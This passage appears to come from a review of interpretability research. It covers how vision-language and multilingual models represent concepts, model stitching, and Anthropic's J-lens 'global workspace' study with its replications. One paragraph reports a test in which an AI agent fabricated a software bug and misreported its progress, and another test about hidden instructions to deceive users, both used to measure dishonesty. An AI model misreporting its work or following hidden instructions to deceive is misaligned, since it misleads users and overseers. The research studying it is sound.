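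Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The original models also gave a similar distribution of answers when the image was blank, which suggests that they relied on habits learned from text. The tuning experiment alone is weaker evidence, since it shows where a repair is easiest, which may not be where the fault lies. Together with the layer-by-layer readout, however, it makes a good case, because a cosine comparison could use vectors that the model's later layers did not use.

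### Shapes without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that vision-language models reason well only about what they can name. They showed models a shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in another image matched it. Qwen3-VL 8B was right 99.7% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars and 57.1% with random squiggles. Directly comparing the model's internal vectors for the shapes gave 86.1% on the squiggles at the best-performing layer. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%, because it invented descriptions and reasoned from them.

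The logit lens showed words for the familiar shapes forming inside Gemma 3 12B. A patch of a star gave unrelated tokens up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and "star" from about layer 34. The earlier layers may already have encoded the concept. *LatentLens* (2026) matched image-patch vectors to text at every layer, with phrases such as "large tower with clocks" for a patch of a church tower, while the logit lens gave interpretable tokens only in late layers.

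Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3-VL 2B arbitrary names for the squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes, so it never required a comparison between images. Accuracy on the comparison task still rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names such as "cup", to 70.2% with human names and to 62.8% with random strings. When asked to reason, the model wrote that the reference and choice D were both bricks. This result is close to Dennett's idea that a label makes something available for comparison. However, the researchers supplied the labels, and they did not intervene on the representation of a name to test whether the comparison depends on it.

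Training directly on image pairs can also close the gap. When Shahgir and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of squiggle images, it reached 98.7% on new squiggles. It also reached 99.4% on simple mazes, which it had not trained on, and 62.8% on the most complex ones. The words that the logit lens decoded from its vectors for different shapes were less distinct than those from the model that had learned ordinary names. So the architecture allows direct visual comparison, but standard training apparently doesn't teach it well. *DepthLM* supports this with a different task. Fine-tuning on text answers alone, with no change to the architecture, produced models that estimated distances about as accurately as specialised vision models.

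Other work adds detail to the view that the language model is the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Masking attention to emphasise those regions raised accuracy in several model families without any training. However, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that some of the keys that later layers compute for image tokens contain artefacts that made perception worse.

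The timing of the conversion can also matter. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that many vision-language models are worse at recalling facts than the language models inside them because they must first form a representation of the person or thing from the image. If the model recognises a face only in its later layers, the early MLP layers that look up facts about names in text have already run.

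### Stitching networks together

Fu and colleagues' main models had a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, with only the connector trained between them. When researchers use this arrangement to compare two networks, they call it model stitching. Let A₁ be the first part of network A, up to some layer, and B₂ the part of network B after some layer. The stitched network computes

y = B₂(s(A₁(x)))

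Researchers keep A₁ and B₂ fixed and train only s, usually a single linear layer, on the task. They then compare the stitched network's accuracy with that of the original networks. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image networks, using a stitching layer that applied the same linear map at every position in the image.

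If the stitched network does well, A's layer contains the information that the task needs, and a simple map can put it into a format that B's later layers (B₂) can use. The method uses B₂ to test for usable information, which avoids an arbitrary choice of probe. It also gives results in easily interpreted units, such as accuracy.

A stitched network can perform well even if the two original networks represent things differently. To tell cats from dogs, for example, the stitching layer only has to send all cats to some region that B₂ classifies as "cat", even if B never puts a real image there. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* found that stitched networks can perform well with activations far from any that the receiving network normally produces. The resulting scores also failed to identify corresponding layers in networks with the same architecture. One alternative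 is to train s to reproduce B's own activations instead of the correct answers.

*Model Stitching* (2023) also found that a layer's activations worked well at almost every proportionally earlier point in the receiving network. This is probably because a later layer has already done the work of the earlier ones, so the receiving network has more layers left than it needs. If so, high accuracy is weak evidence that two layers do the same job.

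*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity only for a specified task, and requires good stitching layers both from network A to network B and from B to A. If A distinguishes dog breeds and B only distinguishes dogs from cats, stitching works both ways for telling cats from dogs, but A can't use B's activations to name the breed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that ordinary stitching checks only the output, so it can miss differences in which inputs each network treats as the same.

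### Languages that meet in the middle layers

A multilingual language model processes all its languages with the same weights, without a connector between them, and training determines whether the languages come to share a format. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. One of their prompts listed French words with Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", so that the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). They chose words that were a single token in both Chinese and English, then used the logit lens to track the probability of each version through the layers.

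The largest model, with 80 layers, showed three phases. Up to layer 40, the logit lens gave an almost uniform distribution over the vocabulary. From layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more likely one only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English version rose together.

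Wendler and colleagues argue that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" rather than translating into English and back, as the model appears to do. Their evidence is that, until about layer 70, most of each vector pointed in directions that have little effect on the logit lens. In their account, the concept space carries more than a choice of word, and it lies closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English. The logit lens can describe a vector only as a mixture of vocabulary tokens, so even a language-neutral concept would show up as a word in some language.

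### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea beyond languages. They borrowed the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one brain region integrates meaning from vision, hearing and other senses. Their hypothesis has two parts. One is that inputs with the same meaning have similar representations in the middle layers, whatever their form. For an English sentence e, its Chinese translation c and an unrelated Chinese sentence u, this predicts

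sim(h(e), h(c)) > sim(h(e), h(u))

where h is the vector at a middle layer and sim is cosine similarity. The other part is that these vectors lie closest to words from the model's dominant training language.

The first prediction held for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models, when compared with mismatched pairs. By the same comparison, it also held for sums written in digits and in words, images and their captions, and sounds and their labels. The evidence for the second prediction varied with the training data. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, its vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English next word than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan 2, trained mainly on Chinese, the vectors for English text were closer to Chinese at one stage. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture, had no clear dominant language. Its vectors were usually closest to symbols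 with no obvious meaning, but its vectors for translations were still similar to each other.

Similar vectors could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues intervened. They took the difference between Llama 3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as the same procedure with Spanish or Chinese words. They also showed another model, Chameleon, an image with two colours and replaced the vectors of one colour's patches with a vector made from English colour words. At the best layers, the model named the new colour, and the untouched one, more than 80% of the time. The untouched colour was a control, because a model that was simply more likely to say the inserted word would have said it for that colour too. The Chameleon test used only 48 simple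 cases, so it provides little evidence about complex scenes.

### One circuit, three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used a learned dictionary of 30 million features to trace how the model reached its answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and helped select the word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

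Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed features at about six times their natural strength, so it is better evidence of what the features do than of how much the model normally relies on them.

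This meets the test of outside use better than most of the evidence so far, because a representation taken from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. It does not show that the model first learned the skill separately in each language and then redescribed it. This case may be unusually clear, because the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

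To see how general the sharing is, they recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

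### Is the shared format English?

The strongest evidence against a purely English format comes from changing the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to 20%. They trained another model on the other four languages alone. For each dictionary feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread across languages:

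H = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language l. H is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for a feature that responds to all languages equally.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, so a model does not need English to develop a shared format. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a basic property of the architecture. This claim goes further than their evidence, because the pattern was absent from their four-layer models, which were trained on simple stories in the same five languages.

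English can still have an advantage in a format that all the languages share. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. The other languages relied more on extra features that select a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual with English as the default output. Harrasse and colleagues' score would not detect this advantage, because it depends on which languages activate a feature, not on which words the feature promotes.

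The two views lead to different predictions about meanings that do not match across languages. A model that replaced its input with English words would lose any distinction that English does not make, while a language-neutral format could keep it. The steering experiments cannot show which view is right, because "good" and "hot" have close equivalents in all the languages tested. Wendler and colleagues suggest studying concepts that carry different emotional values in different languages, and words that cover two concepts in one language but not in another.

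## Conversion into a form the model can report and reason with

When Lindsey and colleagues moved features between languages, the model used one representation for three kinds of output. That does not mean it could have described the representation if asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its count of characters to decide where to end lines, but this does not require a model to state the count or calculate with it.

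In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and a team at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model can report, keep active on request and reason with. They found a small set of directions, each tied to one vocabulary token. Most of the model's processing happens outside these directions.

The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of the brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a person gains conscious access to information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can read. The team claims that something in the model plays a similar functional role, but takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

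### The Jacobian lens

Suppose the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes by a small vector δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is close to linear:

shift in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector. The matrix differs from prompt to prompt because the later layers are nonlinear and attention moves different information in different texts.

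A Jacobian from one prompt therefore mixes what an activation generally makes the model say with the use that this prompt happens to make of it. To isolate the general part, the team averaged over source positions t, over target positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

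lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

A model whose residual stream has only two numbers shows what the matrix J corrects. Suppose the unembedding uses the first number as the score for "spider", but layer ℓ stores the concept in the second. A later layer adds the second number to the first, multiplied by 1.6 in half of all contexts and by 0 in the rest. The average multiplier is 0.8, so J has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0, 1). For the activation (0, 1), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, because it uses the first number directly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the activation by J to get (0.8, 1), so its score is 0.8. The multiplier is never 0.8 in a single context, so this score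 describes a general tendency, not what the model will do in a particular text.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token. In the example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0.8).

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens, another earlier method, also has a matrix for each layer, but researchers train it to match the model's final prediction, which rewards it for guessing the answer early. The team compared all three on a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments before layer 58. (The team numbers layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.)

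They also assembled six sets of prompts that each required a known unspoken step. The J-lens ranked that step higher than the other two lenses did on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find the steps before the answer.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* why an average of local slopes works as a readout. They treat the average future output state as a function f of the activation h. The best linear fit to f has the slope W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, as in ordinary regression. If h follows a normal distribution, the average Jacobian of f (its average local slope) equals W* exactly, by Stein's identity.

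This is easy to check for f(h) = h³, where h is a single number. If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of the slope 3h² is 3, and the regression slope is E[h⁴], which is also 3. If h is always +1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line through the two points has slope 1. Real activations are not normal, so the J-lens has this mismatch between the two slopes as well as the error of fitting a line to a curve. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output.

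### J-space and the swap

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and almost any activation can be written as a combination of them. Such a combination is informative only if it uses few vectors. J-space is therefore defined as the set of activations that are combinations of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. With k = 1, J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With k = 2, it would also include the flat wedge between any two rays.

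The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the non-J-space part. The J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the activation variance.

The team's main intervention exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. For a source token s and a target token t, let V be the matrix with columns v_s and v_t. The strengths of the two concepts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for the overlap between the vectors. The new activation is

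h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. If the activation contains "spider" with strength 3 and "ant" with strength 0.5, it afterwards contains "ant" with strength 3 and "spider" with strength 0.5.

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. After the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

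### The character count on demand

The team used the lens to check whether the character count that governs line breaks is also available for other purposes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and later model than the one in the line-breaking study, short passages with a fixed line width. The model had to continue the passage, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. They then repeated each task, swapping every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

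| Task | Number tokens in the J-lens readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break near the right column | Line break in the same place |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the count appeared in J-space when Sonnet 4.5 had to state it or use it in a further step, and was almost entirely missing when the model only wrapped lines. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, so it had the information each time.

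The first-letter task is the most informative of the three. The model never outputs a number, so the number tokens in the readout cannot simply be the word it is about to say. Changing the number also changes the letter, which some other part of the network has to work out from the number.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the count is not in J-space during line wrapping, the swap has almost nothing to exchange and could hardly have moved the break. The stronger evidence is that the count is absent from J-space, yet the line breaks are still correct.

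How the count gets into J-space remains unknown. In Sonnet 4.5, the team did not trace the curved representation from the line-breaking study, and they have not identified the general mechanism that brings information into J-space. The model might convert the curve into number tokens, or it might count again by a separate route when someone asks. One result from the earlier study favours a common source: in Claude 3.5 Haiku, character sequences that disrupted line breaks also distorted the model's answers about which of two lines was shorter. Moving the count along its curve and then asking the model for the number would settle the question.

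The conversion is also unreliable. In another experiment, the team asked models to silently count the characters in each line while reading. After a line of 40 characters, one model's readout contained "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". With Claude Opus 4.5, the number at the top of the readout matched the true width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

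### A language that the model uses in two ways

The count was missing from J-space during line wrapping, so a fairer test uses information that is present there throughout. The team wrote eight short passages, each in a language the text never named, and gave the model four kinds of task. It had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switched language partway through. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four.

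They then replaced the name with that of another language at the tokens of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French. Its answer also changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, although the label in J-space was now French.

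The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still get the language from it. The experiment shows that the model relies on this kind of direct route to write and detect Spanish, but on the language's name in J-space to answer questions about the language.

Whether the name of a property enters J-space can depend on the model's task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the team instead asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions.

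An instruction can also put a word into J-space without changing the underlying representation. The team showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine the code was in Python. "Python" then rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens readout, but a linear probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Properties the text actually had moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The reverse also happened. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout.

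The model therefore seems to keep two representations at once. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's claim that redescription makes a copy in a new format and leaves the original procedure in place.

### Which part of a concept the model reports and reasons with

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so these directions unsurprisingly affect its output. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model's answer changed to "Rugby". To find out whether J-space has a special role, the team needed to compare it with other directions that carry the same concept.

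They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before the model's response to a request such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part of each vector, made of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. They then scaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same size and repeated the swap with each separately.

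They did the same for two-step questions like the one about the spider. The vector came from prompts that implied the same unspoken concept but asked different things about it, and the vector's J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| Direction swapped | Report: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
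| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

When the team prevented the concept from re-entering J-space at later layers, swapping the rest of the vector had almost no effect (last row). Later layers must therefore have converted some of the swapped content into J-space, and the model reasoned with the result. This is direct evidence that a network can convert content between formats within a single pass.

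The team scaled the parts to equal size in the report experiment, so the comparison shows which directions the model reads but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

Another worry is that the vector for "spider" in the spider question might contain a trace of "8", so that swapping in "ant" also inserts the answer "6". If so, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. But the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

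On a set of 50 such questions, the swap made the new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps also worked across languages. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the Chinese antonym of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the readout, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Wendler and colleagues had observed that English words surface in the middle layers, and this result adds an intervention to that observation.

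In longer calculations, the intermediate results appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 ranked first in the readout of Opus 4.5 at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. The team then ran the same calculation on Sonnet 4.5 and replaced individual intermediate results with 63. When 63 replaced 42, the model answered 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced 21, the model answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later steps thus operate on whatever number is in place, as a general procedure would.

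In the addition at the start, by contrast, swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model seems to add them outside J-space and write only the result into it.

### One swap for many questions

If many parts of the network read the same representation, a single change to it should produce the right change in each of them. Researchers tested this with prompts that asked different things about the same country, such as its capital, its language and its continent. They replaced "France" with "China" in the representation in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

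The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question, or 192 trials. The swap made the correct new answer the top-ranked one in 76 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, month swaps had partial success, animal swaps rarely worked, and number-word swaps failed in all 48.

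Most of the failures occurred where the concept was already weak in J-space. For number words, the model may do arithmetic on small whole numbers outside J-space, as it did with 4 + 17, or it may represent those numbers in J-space along directions that do not match the number tokens. The team's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The result for countries meets the requirement of outside use more fully than the evidence from tracing a single circuit, because changing one vector in the same way altered the output of several different computations. As with Haiku's antonyms, it does not show that the model first held the knowledge in a narrower form.

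### What fails without J-space

The team also removed J-space contents in bulk. At each token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that any damage would come from disrupted reasoning rather than a blocked word. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different numbers of layers.

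Heavy ablation of J-space reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero, but it affected most next-word predictions in ordinary text much less. The team tried 14 tasks. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. With J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

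On school mathematics problems, removing J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer straight away. The team's explanation is that the written steps replace those the model would otherwise have to keep in J-space.

The researchers interpret the overall pattern as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The division fits some tasks better than others. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both test knowledge, but only the trivia scores collapsed, perhaps because trivia requires producing an answer and multiple choice requires recognising one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need J-space.

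A small experiment makes the division more precise. The prompts hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the hinted concept from the early J-space layers left naming almost unaffected, but made the model about five times as likely to say the word when it had to avoid it. Removing the concept from the late layers made the model less likely to say the word in both conditions. So early J-space contents can help to hold back a word, while late ones help to produce it.

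The team also changed J-space through training. If the same representations serve report and reasoning, teaching a model what it would say about a situation should change what it does there. They trained Haiku 4.5 on transcripts of unfinished tasks, each interrupted by a request to reflect, and taught it to answer with ethical principles. They never trained it on the behaviour itself. In a test where an agent had fabricated a software bug and then had to report on its progress, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for ethical and reflective words raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement, so the rest did not depend on the removed vectors.

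### Layers, capacity and broadcast

The J-space has these properties only in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Before the band, the readouts are mostly noise. Within it, the same concepts tend to stay at the top of the readout from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the readout turns into a prediction of the next word.

Since these measurements all depend on the lens, the start of the band could reflect the lens rather than the model. An experiment without the lens points to the same depth. The team fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of the token embeddings e_A and e_B of two country names, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. At each layer they measured what fraction of the way the activation had moved from its value for country B alone to its value for country A alone. In the early layers, this fraction rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped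 between them at a threshold value of α, as if the activation represented one country rather than a blend.

The capacity of J-space depends on what one counts. At a typical position in the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active beyond what random directions would explain, but many of them represent aspects of the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was all animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category through its member words. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

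Two activities can also compete. The team had models copy a sentence while thinking of citrus fruits and either farm animals or a sum. Words for fruits and animals shared a token position about as often as chance would predict. Words for fruits and the answer to the sum almost never did, and the answer reached the top of the readout less often than when the model only had the sum to do (72% against 95%).

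The weights suggest how J-space contents reach so many parts of the network. In the middle of the band, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of single neurons hardly more than random ones. The team also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully from one position to another, and called the top 1% of heads in the band "broadcast heads."

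Disabling these heads mainly damaged J-space. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the readout's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, against 86% after disabling the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, against 2% with random heads disabled. The effect on reporting was much larger. In one experiment, the team inserted the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, then asked whether it had detected an implanted thought. Disabling the broadcast heads cut the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads did not reduce this rate.

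### Objections and replies

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it cannot name a concept that takes several tokens. For example, "blackmail" appears only as "black". To address this, the team built a template lens that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it, and averaged the activations just before it would appear. They then subtracted the average for all other words and rescaled the result to account for correlations between dimensions. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", which no swap of single-token vectors could do. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

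Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would produce only a list of words. A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model has connected them. The team considers it plausible that J-space encodes such connections and the lens misses them.

The early layers may hold nothing the model could report, or they may hold reportable content in a form the lens cannot read. Yan and colleagues' analysis supports the second possibility, since the lens's errors are largest far from the output. The experiment with blended country names suggests that something in the model does change at about layer 38, where the band starts, but it does not show that earlier layers hold nothing reportable.

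Anthropic invited outside comments on the study and published them as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their comments, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of workspace theory, compare J-space with the brain. They initially objected that the team had not shown sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, and that 25 active concepts was too many, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. The experiments with blended inputs, word lists and competing tasks address these objections, and the two neuroscientists accept the results as signs of limited capacity, though not necessarily with the same limits as in humans.

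Dehaene and Naccache regard the absence of recurrence as a key difference. In the brain, loops between regions keep information in the workspace active, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. They mention two things that may reduce this difference. Successive layers can do successive steps, as with 21, 42 and 49, and the model reads back the tokens it writes. The school mathematics result fits the second point. The lack of loops limits how many steps the model can take without writing, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the model reports and reasons with a small part of its representations.

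Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team also adapted a test that Dehaene and Naccache had suggested from research on conditioning. The last word of a sequence depends on the first, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a variable number of other words between them. In preliminary results, ablating J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

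Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long make a more probing criticism in the same collection. They accept that models have a privileged set of representations but are less sure that these form one connected system, because each could have its wide influence through a separate mechanism. Finding that J-lens vectors affect many parts of the network would not settle this, since the lens selects vectors for their effect on the output.

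The criticism is strongest against the measurements of amplification. It also applies to the team's additional comparisons, which used dictionary features but sorted them by how closely they matched J-lens vectors. The broadcast heads are better evidence for a shared mechanism, though Butlin and colleagues note that average scores could hide heads that carry only fragments of J-space. They also point out that the theory requires separate specialised modules, which the team did not look for.

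### Replications

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the evidence compelling that models have a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate results during a single pass. This description is narrower than a global workspace and leaves out most of the comparison with the brain. Nanda has more doubts about the tool, the J-lens, than about the finding, and expects it to be useful but limited in practice, for example for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

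*JLence* is an independent reimplementation of the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. It compares the Jacobians with direct measurements of the effect of slightly changing an activation, and the two agree to within 1–2%. This confirms that the lens computes what its definition requires, but it does not show whether small models have a workspace.

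Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size in Qwen3-8B. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others involve a few positions with wide influence. Building the lens from only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at recovering the right intermediate concepts. The team also tried to separate the lens's predictions of the next few tokens from its readings of more lasting concepts, but the two rose and fell together. A word in the readout may therefore be an intermediate result or just a word the model is about to output, and the lens alone does not always distinguish them.

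One replication attempt, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, did not succeed. GPT-2 is much older and weaker than the models in the original study, which covered only large production models. The Anthropic team does not know how the workspace scales with size or whether small models have one. Its swaps worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in the two larger models, so the failure in GPT-2 could mean that the workspace develops as models grow. It could equally mean that the lens reads small models badly, and only interventions that do not depend on the lens could distinguish these explanations.

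## Whether learned knowledge becomes a new concept the model can use

The country swaps did not show what form the model's knowledge of France had earlier in training. To watch knowledge change form, researchers have to control how the model gets it. Some train a model on data that imply a rule without stating it, while others put an invented structure into the prompt. Both groups then give the model a task that was not in the data.

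*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) says that to deserve comparison with a human concept, a feature must connect different descriptions of one thing, respond most strongly to that thing alone, and affect what the model does. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet meets these conditions. A feature can meet them without being a new concept. A model that learns a new name for the bridge could attach the name to the old feature, and everything it knew about the bridge would then apply to the name.

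### Rules inferred from scattered examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks of this kind. One data set gave distances between known cities and five cities with code names. A typical document put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. Each distance places the city on a circle around the known one, so no single document identifies the city, but the circles from several documents cross at Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise so that the model could not match the distances against ones it had memorised.

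After about 5,000 examples per place, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, although no training example had asked for a name. When it had to pick a place's typical food and the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%. It did this without writing out any reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how likely the model was to give the same answers when asked about a different code name.

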